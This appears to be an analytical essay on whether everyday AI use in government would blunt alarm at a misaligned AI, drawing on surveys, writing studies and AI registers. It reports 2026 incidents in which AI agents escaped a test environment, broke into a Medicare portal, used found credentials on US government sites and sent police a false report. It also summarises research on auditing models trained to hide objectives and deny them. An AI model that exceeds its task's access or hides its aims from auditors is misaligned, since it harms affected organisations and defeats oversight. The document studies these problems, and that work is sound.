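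People may object to a chatbot writing a speech partly because a speech is supposed to be the speaker's own. But they already know that aides write speeches, so the objection cannot be simply that someone else supplied the words. A human speechwriter answers to the politician and can be fired, while a chatbot is the product of a company that the politician may have to regulate. That difference applies equally to a chatbot's advice about Medicare, but voters seldom see evidence of such advice.

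### Common and still taboo

Private habits in Congress suggest the same thing as the public episodes. One staffer told Politico that AI use is still taboo and that colleagues mostly keep quiet about it, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. A single anonymous remark is weak evidence of a general attitude, and Luna's openness counts against it. Still, AI use can be common and remain embarrassing. If most staff use AI and few mention it, each may overestimate how much the others would disapprove.

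Staff cannot tell from the rules what to expect of one another. House guidance forbids them to put constituents' information into a chatbot, generate deepfakes, use AI to make personnel decisions or let it finalize legislation. AI may help write a bill as long as a person finishes it, so Luna's claim to the reporter that the law bars AI-written legislation is doubtful. Penalties can range from losing access to the tools to dismissal, fines and prison, but nobody The Washington Post asked knew of a formal punishment in either chamber. A former senior Republican staffer described his office as a "free-for-all", and most of the staff the Post interviewed said they did not know the rules.

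Rules that few people know cannot coordinate officials the way Dragu and Polborn describe. An aide who has never read the House guidance cannot guess which use of AI would make her colleagues object. Detection also depends mostly on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves, and an aide who uses AI has some reason not to report.

Individual offices do enforce limits, however, and several restrict the use of AI to write in the politician's name. Sydney Broome, the 22-year-old press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, estimates that Claude saves her three or four hours a week. She asks it for reporters' contact details, but she writes to the reporters herself and does not use AI to produce anything in Fields's name. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to streamline their work but not to generate floor speeches or other final products, and her office holds spot checks. A Republican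 press secretary who found her assistant breaking the office's policy had what she called a "very robust conversation" with the assistant. These people use AI or work beside those who do, and routine use has narrowed their objections to particular uses rather than removing them.

Competition could weaken offices' limits on AI use. The same press secretary thought other offices had an unfair advantage, because hers could produce many more opinion articles if it relaxed its limits. A Democratic staffer said his office was exploring how to use a lawmaker's past statements to get an AI tool to write in the lawmaker's voice. He had heard that another office was managing to do this, and he wanted to try it. If most offices did the same, one that refused would be at a disadvantage.

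Embarrassment also changes what investigators can learn from secrecy. Suppose an aide deleted a chat log after a chatbot recommended a policy. In an office where people talk openly about AI, the deletion would be odd and worth pursuing. Where AI use is common but taboo, many innocent aides delete their logs to avoid looking lazy, so the deletion is weaker evidence of wrongdoing. A taboo therefore protects people against a misaligned AI less than it might appear to, because people keep using AI but remove the evidence.

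### The disclosure penalty in an experiment

The disclosure penalty is the loss of trust or approval people suffer when others learn they used AI. News stories are a poor way to measure it, because a photograph, a rival party or a slow news day can change the reaction. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) measured a version of it under controlled conditions in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom.

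Participants first named a political or social issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign that took the opposite position and wanted to contact people about the issue. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its stated purpose was to inform or to persuade. This gave four groups of about 450 people in each country. Participants rated the prospect of such contact on seven-point scales, without talking to a campaigner or a chatbot.

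The table gives the average difference that each detail made, with 95% confidence intervals for the effect of AI.

| Outcome | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 (−0.72 to −0.45) | −0.55 (−0.67 to −0.43) | −0.50 and −0.57 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 (0.43 to 0.68) | +0.48 (0.37 to 0.59) | +0.38 and +0.40 |
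| Perceived positive impact | −0.44 (−0.58 to −0.29) | −0.31 (−0.44 to −0.18) | −0.30 and −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | +0.38 (0.23 to 0.54) | +0.50 (0.35 to 0.64) | +0.42 and +0.56 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 (0.04 to 0.34) | +0.27 (0.13 to 0.42) | +0.87 and +0.79 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (−0.17 to 0.21) | −0.03 (−0.21 to 0.14) | −0.18 (not significant) and −0.23 |

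The effects on acceptability and on the organization's reputation are about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. This is clearly more than noise, but it doesn't suggest outrage. In the United States, people rated the acceptability of outreach from an opposing campaign at about 3.9 on average when it came from a human and 3.3 when it came from an AI chatbot. The midpoint of the scale was 4, so people were lukewarm even about human callers.

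People seem to have disliked the chatbot and persuasion for different reasons. An open attempt to persuade mostly made them feel that their freedom to hold an opinion was under threat, and AI added little to that feeling. AI had a larger effect than persuasion on agreement with the statement that this is not how campaigns should operate. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch interpret this as a judgement about who may properly take part in political communication, since voters can at least in principle hold a human campaigner to account for what she says. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the results in the table.

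Contrary to another of their predictions, the penalty for a persuasive chatbot was no larger than the separate penalties for persuasion and for AI use added together. It equaled their sum in the United States and was smaller on four of the six outcomes in the United Kingdom. British participants rated an organization about 0.63 points more negatively for using AI to inform people, but only about 0.33 points more negatively for using it to persuade them. Once they disapproved of a campaign, learning that it used AI made less difference. The same may happen with politicians, in which case discovering their AI use would do the most harm to those whom people had trusted.

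The experiment differs from the four episodes. A chatbot that talks to voters on a campaign's behalf does more than one that edits a prime minister's speech, and participants imagined a campaign they disagreed with. People might forgive a politician they like, or an official who used AI to check spelling. The results show a disclosure penalty in early 2026 for one conspicuous use of AI, but not how large the penalty would be for uses in which AI does less.

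### Disapproval of the user and openness to the message

Participants disapproved of the AI outreach but were just as willing to take part in it. The confidence intervals are consistent with a fall in willingness of at most about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people cared enough about their chosen issues to talk to anyone about them. In the United Kingdom, the average may also hide two opposite tendencies. Willingness fell slightly when the chatbot offered information and rose slightly when it tried to persuade, though neither change was statistically reliable. Britons who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the chatbot, perhaps because it spared them an argument with a person.

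Disapproving of someone for using AI is therefore different from resisting what the AI produces. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, but they note a growing number of experiments in which AI messages and conversations have that effect. A voter could think less of a party for sending a chatbot, but still talk to the chatbot and be persuaded. A minister might think that colleagues who rely on AI are lazy, and still accept a good argument that one of their chatbots wrote.

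This separation weakens the hope that people would unite against a misaligned AI. People mainly disapprove of the organization or politician that used the system. In the Luna episode the press laughed at the congresswoman and her staff, and in the Burnham episode the opposition criticized the government. Punishing the user makes sense when AI is only a tool. If the system had its own goals, the same reaction would leave it in place, and aides would take more care to remove signs of its use, such as the time stamp.

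Fear of public disapproval could still help, even if nobody suspects the AI. Politicians who fear embarrassment have a reason to supervise their staff, as Slotkin does, and supervision could turn up a problem that nobody was looking for. A party that expects to lose trust by using a chatbot might use a person instead. Both responses would reduce the AI's opportunities, but mostly in drafting and outreach, where outsiders can see it at work, and much less in private advice.

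### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The four episodes are only weak evidence that familiarity has changed little. The last one involved the least AI and came after fifteen months of growing use, yet a prime minister's office still felt obliged to respond. But the cases differ in country, politician and level of AI involvement, and we know of each only because it caused a stir.

Such cases can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 2025 outsiders discover AI help in 10 political speeches and newspapers report 8 of them. In 2027 they discover it in 100 speeches and newspapers report 20. Readers would see more than twice as many embarrassing stories, even though the chance that a discovery led to a story had fallen from 80% to 20%. To detect that fall, a researcher would also need to count the discoveries that newspapers didn't report.

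Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, described something close to one of these uncounted discoveries when she told The Washington Post that she had begun to notice speeches on the senate floor that AI had clearly written. She called this funny. Hulse uses AI herself for policy research, speeches and legislation, in a state where lawmakers have no full-time staff. Her reaction fits the argument from routine use, since she recognized AI in her colleagues' political work and was not alarmed. But she is only one person, and she was reacting to stilted speeches, not to learning that a chatbot had chosen a policy.

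In the outreach experiment, participants who saw AI as riskier penalized the organization more for using it. On the fitted averages, an American who rated AI's risk at 3 out of 7 would mark the organization down by about 0.27 points, and one who rated it at 7 by about 0.79. In the United Kingdom, the figures are about 0.13 and 0.81. This suggests, indirectly, that the penalty could plausibly shrink a good deal without disappearing if familiarity made people much less worried about AI.

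Worry was still high when the researchers asked, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. The average score for perceived risk was 5.15 in the United States and 5.07 in the United Kingdom. Growing use had evidently not made people relaxed about AI, though without an earlier score on the same questions nobody can tell whether worry was rising or falling. Comparing calm and worried people at one moment is also weak evidence of how a person's views change as they get used to AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may become less afraid of it, or may see enough mistakes to become more careful.

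Neither the episodes nor the experiment tests whether familiarity with AI changes how alarmed people are. Researchers could test this directly by having some participants do office work with AI for several weeks and others do it without, then showing both groups the same discovery about a minister. They would have to ask separately whether participants thought less of the minister, suspected the AI system of having its own aims, and expected other people to act. The outreach experiment covers only something like the first question. Familiarity could easily make people less disapproving of a minister who uses a chatbot but leave them just as alarmed by a chatbot that lied to her.

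## Whether an AI's agenda could be told apart from ordinary assistance

An AI system that misleads a minister can alarm people only if someone finds out what it did. Suppose a transport minister has to decide what to do with a loss-making rural railway line. An official asks the ministry's AI system to turn a file of forty documents into a two-page briefing. The file discusses four options: closing the line, subsidizing it, replacing it with buses, and leasing it to a local operator. The briefing leaves out the lease, and the minister closes the line. Six months later, a journalist learns that a consultant's report in the file had found that the lease was the cheapest option.

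Before blaming an AI with its own agenda, an investigator would have to establish whether anyone used AI for the briefing, whether the AI changed the decision, and whose aim the change served. Routine use mostly affects the first question, because the answer is so often yes. The claim that an agenda would still stand out depends on whether anyone can tell whose aim the AI served, and the evidence is thinnest on that question.

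### Was AI used?

The journalist might start with the briefing's prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or chatbots. Half were by human writers, and half were by chatbots working from the same titles. On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance, flagging 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, though they were confident in their answers. Five people who often used chatbots for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, without any training. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

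Individuals were less reliable than the group. One of the five recognized only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time. Russell and colleagues tested only articles written entirely by a person or entirely by a 2024 AI model, so their results may not hold for a briefing that an official has half rewritten.

If the finding carries over to ministries, routine use will make AI text easier to spot, because more officials will know what it looks like. But recognizing the style of a briefing does not help anyone notice that an option is missing from it.

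The journalist could also consult an AI register, a public list of the AI systems a government says it uses. Canada released its first government-wide register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on it. About 86% were for government employees rather than the public, and many of these search, summarize or draft documents. If the railway ministry were Canadian, its briefing tool might well be listed. But an entry describes a tool and doesn't record when people used it, so the journalist would learn only that officials could have used AI for the briefing, not whether they did.

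The register also has little information about how people work with the systems. Many entries include nothing about possible errors, and few cover how staff learn to interpret the results. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which helps flag high-risk travellers, draws on 28 banks of personal data, yet its entry barely covers how officers review the flags. Das and colleagues studied only the register, so they cannot say whether the officers' actual practice is any better.

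A missing entry proves little either. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear on the register. Chinook, a tool with a documented role in processing visa applications, is not listed under that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the immigration department had left it out or listed it under another name.

Vendors' own documents have different gaps. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies, asks companies that sell AI to governments to fill in a 23-question fact sheet. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets on a three-point scale. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. Vendors were better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 sheets got the top score for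 this.

Several vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the sheet as a way to attract customers, which helps explain the pattern. The researchers still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation, since an agency can follow up a vague answer with a better question. For the railway briefing, a typical sheet would confirm that the tool summarizes documents. It would probably not describe the training data, and an investigator would need that description to judge whether the vendor had caused the omission.

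### Did AI change the decision?

Even if the official used AI, the minister might have closed the line anyway. To measure the AI's influence, an investigator needs some idea of what people would have done without it.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared what people wrote themselves with what a chatbot wrote for them. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote a paragraph on each of three political proposals. A chatbot then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the person's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the chatbot's version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases,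 and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The table shows how much AI changed the ratings on average, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What readers judged | Change with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
| How clear it was | +9.5 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
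| How extreme the writer's political opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |

Writers liked seeming clearer but mostly objected to seeming more extreme. In a follow-up study with 669 new writers, those warned about such changes before editing edited no more often than the others. The changes were smaller when the chatbot worked from the writer's full paragraph, but they persisted even when it was asked only to improve that paragraph.

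An official's approval is therefore weak evidence that a briefing says what she would have written herself. The comparison has limits, because study participants were giving opinions, while an official has to answer for a briefing and may know the subject well enough to edit more. The main study also measured readers' impressions, not decisions. But Röttger and colleagues found in a further experiment that AI-assisted text persuaded readers more when the AI had distorted it more, so the changes may influence a minister who reads it.

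Comparing thousands of paragraphs with human originals revealed a shift of 4.5 points, which nobody could have detected by reading one paragraph. A ministry doesn't have such originals if officials begin with an AI draft. It could create some by having officials list the options themselves before they open the draft, for a random sample of briefings. If the AI left out a listed option in 15 of 100 briefings, someone could examine those 15.

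The wording of a request can also change the advice. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, tested chatbots with the kind of prompts it expected officials to write. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes a test in which a chatbot answered two emails, each asking for an evidence-based position on AI regulation. It favoured strong regulation when replying to the office of a German centre-left politician, and caution when replying to the office of a centre-right one. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, and the chatbot may have been responding to those.

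Another of its tests is cleaner because it changed only the source of an argument. A chatbot rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The tests were small and similar changes sometimes had no effect, but the results show that a briefing can lean one way without anyone intending it. The railway briefing might have left out the lease because the official mentioned in passing that the minister disliked private operators.

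People outside government can conclude little about whether a chatbot influenced a policy, even when the policy closely resembles the chatbot's answer. After the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that produced many of the figures, and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula for reducing trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls this an extreme and unprovable example of chatbot influence. The formula was simple enough that officials could have thought of it themselves.

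Chat logs would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely get them. New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain a few ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. The government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". In Germany, the digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official capacity, although he had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. If a ministry counts such use as private, an investigator may find no official record of a conversation that shaped a policy.

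### Whose aim did the change serve?

Suppose the logs show that the official asked for all the options, that the AI left out the lease, and that the minister would have chosen the lease if it had been listed. The omission changed the decision, but it may have been a mistake. To show that the AI had an aim of its own, investigators would have to learn something about the model itself.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect an AI's hidden agenda. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they deliberately trained a misaligned model by rewarding it with a scoring system it could exploit, then compared techniques for diagnosing the problem. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a human research team with the model's training data and its weights, the numbers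 that determine how it responds, uncovered the hidden objective, but a team that could only send prompts and read the replies did not.

With so few teams, differences in skill could explain part of the result. Researchers later used AI investigators instead, which can repeat the same audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI investigator solved the challenge in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many run in parallel raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. Anthropic had used the same challenge to develop the investigators, so these rates may overstate their ability.

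Results from a larger test are less discouraging about what investigators can learn from outputs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool, which used another AI system to write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Tools that read the model's internals did less well.

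| Audit | What the investigators could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human team | Prompts and replies only | Did not find the objective |
| Marks and colleagues, human team | Weights and training data | Found the objective |
| Anthropic, one AI investigator | Chat, training data and model internals | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic, pooled AI investigators | Chat, training data and model internals | 42% of attempts |
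| Sheshadri and colleagues, AI investigator | Chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AI investigator | Chat and the best prompt-writing tool | 58% of runs |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the models and the investigators differed. Sheshadri and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of ten guesses was right. Success also varied between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator spotted a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

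A ministry that sees only a model's outputs would be worse off than these investigators. The investigators could question a model for as long as their budget allowed, while a minister may see only finished briefings. The best tool also needed a way to make the model continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. And researchers had planted the hidden behaviours, which may not resemble those of real models, as Anthropic warns about its own tests.

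Every model in the larger test also had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag an ordinary model. Suppose 1 in 1,000 government systems had a hidden agenda, and an investigator correctly identified it 58% of the time but also wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary systems. Out of 1,000 systems, the investigator would wrongly flag about 50, and only about 1% of all flags would be correct.

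A ministry can still learn a good deal from a system's outputs about whether it leans one way. Goyal and colleagues tested what auditors need to measure how differently a model treats two groups. The number of questions an auditor could ask and the computing power available for the analysis mattered more than access to the model's internals. Access mattered more for detecting lies. The experiment on group treatment used small artificial models, so it is only a rough guide to a chatbot that writes briefings.

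In the railway case, the ministry could run the same request 200 times, naming one company as the potential operator in half of the runs and its rival in the other half. Suppose the lease was missing from 48 of the first 100 briefings and 12 of the second 100. The gap of 36 percentage points would be about six times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. The ministry would then know that the system treated the two companies differently, but not whether this came from the vendor, something in the training data, or an aim of the system's own.

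Running the same test on other vendors' systems would help narrow down the cause. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, and concluded that the cause was probably something common to current AI writing tools. If several vendors' systems dropped the lease equally often, an agenda peculiar to the ministry's system would be less likely.

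### Records that would separate the explanations

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case that resembles the railway briefing. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The AI provider has the model and its training data, and can trace the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm has the prompts, logs and stored documents, and can reach a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the assistant steered clients, but cannot tell whether the cause was the model or the inputs someone gave it.

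A ministry is in the firm's position if it keeps full logs, but closer to the regulator's if it keeps only finished briefings. The table shows the same approach applied to the missing lease.

| Explanation | Records to check | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The documents the system received, and repeated runs on the same file | The consultant's report never reached the system, or the lease drops out at random |
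| Vendor bias | The vendor's standing instructions, training data and version history, and tests of other vendors' systems | The vendor's instructions or training choices favour certain options, and other systems keep the lease |
| A user's instruction | The official's prompts, earlier drafts and edits | The official asked for only three options, or deleted the lease herself |
| The AI's own aim | All of these records, the model's internals and many past briefings | The system keeps favouring one outcome, and no document, instruction or choice by the vendor explains it |

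A user's instruction is the easiest explanation to check, as long as the ministry has kept the prompts. An error is also fairly easy to check if the system recorded which documents it used. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the full text given to a model for a request usually disappears after the request unless someone has arranged to log it, so the journalist, arriving six months later, might find that no record was kept.

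When it repeats the runs, the ministry may also be testing a different system from the one that wrote the briefing, because the vendor may have updated or retired the model since the official used it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each output to the exact model version, settings and documents used to produce it. They present their whole procedure as a starting point that nobody has yet evaluated on a set of real investigations.

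Vendor bias and an aim of the AI's own are the hardest to tell apart, because both may come from training and produce the same briefings. The difference depends partly on what people at the vendor intended, so their emails and training instructions could matter as much as evidence from inside the model. Past briefings would also help, since a system that always shortens lists to three options probably has a crude habit rather than an aim. An investigator would have better grounds to suspect that the system was working toward closure if it omitted the lease in one briefing, understated passenger numbers in another and questioned the local operator's finances in a third.

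Even then, the investigator would reach that conclusion mainly by ruling out alternatives, and each gap in the records leaves one open. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of causes includes corrupted data, malicious instructions and harmful output from a model that is working normally, but not an aim that a model acquired by accident in training. An investigator using the list could easily attribute such a case to normal operation.

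Outsiders may also struggle to get the access they need after a much more serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. A ministry would have more bargaining power before signing a contract than after a briefing goes wrong, and could use it to require logs, version records and access for outside auditors.

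## How people reacted when AI agents acted on their own

Nobody has yet caught an AI system pursuing political aims of its own inside a government. The nearest test of how people would react came in 2026, when AI agents from several companies got into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. Chatbots were by then familiar in many government offices, but the incidents still led to subpoenas, tough questioning in parliament and a prime minister's complaint to the head of OpenAI. This suggests that familiarity had not dulled people's alarm at everything AI did, although they mostly blamed the companies rather than the agents.

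### What happened and when people found out

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites*. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, Anthropic's agents had also hacked outside companies, and Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May.

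In June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. A day after Australia announced this in September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Conger, Swanson and Kang report in *OpenAI’s systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that the agents tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site, and used login details they had found online to collect census data. OpenAI said that none of the US incidents was a breach. The article also names Meta among the companies whose agents had misbehaved, and reports that in every case the companies learned what their agents had done only afterwards.

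| Incident | When it became public | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (July) | July | 51 House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic in August |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files (June) | 24 September | Australia's prime minister complains to OpenAI and sets up a task force |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites (summer) | 25 September | Three agencies report no harm or no loss of private data |
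| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false homicide report (July) | October | US regulators, already investigating, demand testimony from Anthropic executives |

The delays in disclosing the incidents matter because people can't react to an action they don't know about. The Medicare break-in became public 97 days after it happened. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and texts released in November, shows that the agency's staff opened the message almost 36 hours later.

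### Blame for the companies

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare agent much like a trespasser, saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal kept refusing it, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him. But he complained to Sam Altman, and much of the complaint was about how long OpenAI had taken to tell the government. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A task force would consider whether someone had committed a crime and whether the law was fit for such cases, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

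A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney in October. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon conceded the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He said it had waited to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

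The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, as Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more than 50 pages each of demands for documents, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

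The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, went furthest in treating the agents as tools. He said log reviews showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). He also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests cause harm, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports. The Associated Press described agents going beyond their instructions. Both descriptions partly fit the Medicare case, since a person asked for research on medical spending but nobody asked for a break-in.

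Some people who found the incidents disturbing still didn't think the agents had sinister aims. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a House task force on AI, told The New York Times that the agents were going "sort of berserk" over mundane tasks and weren't trying to do anything nefarious. SlashGear's *ChatGPT Goes Rogue* was more dismissive, calling the US government incidents "agent spam". It found no sign of an independent agenda and suggested that stories of uncontrollable AI help OpenAI impress investors and gain influence over regulation. Such suspicion could make a genuine warning from an AI company easy to ignore.

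Blaming the company has a practical advantage over blaming the user, because OpenAI can retrain its models and search its records. Mocking Representative Luna put pressure on someone who couldn't change the model. OpenAI told the Australian committee that the share of its computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage", and said it was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing possible incidents. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that pressure on a developer can at least lead it to fund a search for incidents.

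To blame a company for an AI agent's actions, people have to know whose agent it was. Transluce, a research laboratory that investigated the US government incidents, found further uncontrolled activity on Justice Department, Commerce Department and state government sites. The laboratory could not firmly tie all of it to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

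### How much of the alarm was about AI

Breaking into a government computer is an offence in Australia whoever does it, so an ordinary hack would also have caused some of the anger. But the damage was small by the standards of recent Australian breaches. In 2022, hackers obtained the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. OpenAI's agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient's records. Albanese nevertheless raised the incident with Altman and announced it while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

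AI is one likely reason for this attention. Other likely reasons are that the agent had entered a government system, the company had kept quiet for weeks, and Australia was already in dispute with large American technology firms over its social media rules. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, also called the incident unacceptable but assured Australians that its impact was "relatively minor".

The released emails suggest that the staff closest to the technical details were calmer than the politicians. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact and treated it as a software vulnerability to verify and fix. On 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email, someone in the responsible minister's office asked whether the agency had consulted Australia's AI Safety Institute. It had not, and the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, explained that staff had so far handled the incident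 as a cybersecurity matter. He offered to contact the institute the following week. The minister's office suggested doing so on Monday because people would ask when the institute had been told.

This exchange somewhat supports the argument from routine use, since an agency found an AI agent inside its system and did not at first treat the AI as the important part. But the security staff had a vulnerability to fix, and it was sensible to do that first. There is no evidence in their messages that they were calm because they used chatbots themselves.

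The wider public was worried about AI at the time. In an AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers can't show how much of the worry came from the incidents, but they suggest that familiarity with AI had not made the public indifferent.

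### Routine use carried on

None of the measures reported from Australia, Britain or the United States cut officials' own use of AI. Australia ordered every government department to replace old computer systems faster, according to AAP's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). That makes break-ins harder but doesn't limit who may ask a chatbot for advice. Australian security agencies even wanted closer ties with AI developers, and called for the country to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their most advanced models there so that the government could gain "access and influence" over the systems.

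Britain's October Budget funded both protection against AI's risks and wider use of AI. It gave the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, another £120 million to work on standards against those risks. It set aside £60 million to support contracts for using AI in areas including the health service, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to detect cyber threats, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

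In a round of interviews in early December, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "incredibly worried" about the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. In the same round, he defended officials' use of AI to write government policy papers, which a newspaper had reported. LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* reports that he wanted AI to support the basic research and writing so that public servants could concentrate on judgement.

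His answers fit the reply to the argument from routine use, since he wanted a whole civil service to use AI and still feared what an uncontrolled system might do. They also fit part of the argument itself, because finding AI behind a policy paper did not trouble him, though he was the minister responsible for AI. He thought the percentage of a document written by AI was probably the wrong thing to look at. He distinguished writing from judgement, but the two are harder to separate than he made it sound. The drafts written by the Ming emperor's secretaries, for example, in effect became decisions.

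Departments may have tightened their rules without announcing it, and a few months is a short time for any change to appear in adoption figures. But keeping routine AI while fixing old software was a reasonable response to these incidents. The agent that entered the Medicare portal came from outside, so taking chatbots away from Australian officials would not have stopped it.

### Attention to later disclosures

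If people were getting used to agents that misbehave, later disclosures should have drawn less attention than earlier ones. Some evidence suggests they did. The three US agencies responded to the September disclosure with short statements that they had found no harm, or no access to private information. Most of the cases at the 100 or more organizations that OpenAI notified were never reported in the news.

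But the Medicare disclosure came two months after the Hugging Face attack and led a head of government to speak on camera, whereas the best-documented congressional response to the earlier attack was a pair of letters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that the letters' 51 signatories also called for hearings. Attention seems to have depended more on whose system an agent had entered, and what it did there, than on the order of the disclosures. The agencies that issued brief statements also had less reason for alarm, since much of the information lost from their sites was already public.

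Earlier incidents probably made Australian officials more nervous. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff emailed Services Australia after reading that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents overseas, and asked whether the company might make the Medicare breach public too. The briefing prepared for the minister that day rated the breach low in impact but sensitive, because the press was already covering AI security incidents heavily. If the breach had been the first of its kind anywhere, the minister's staff might have left it to the technicians for longer.

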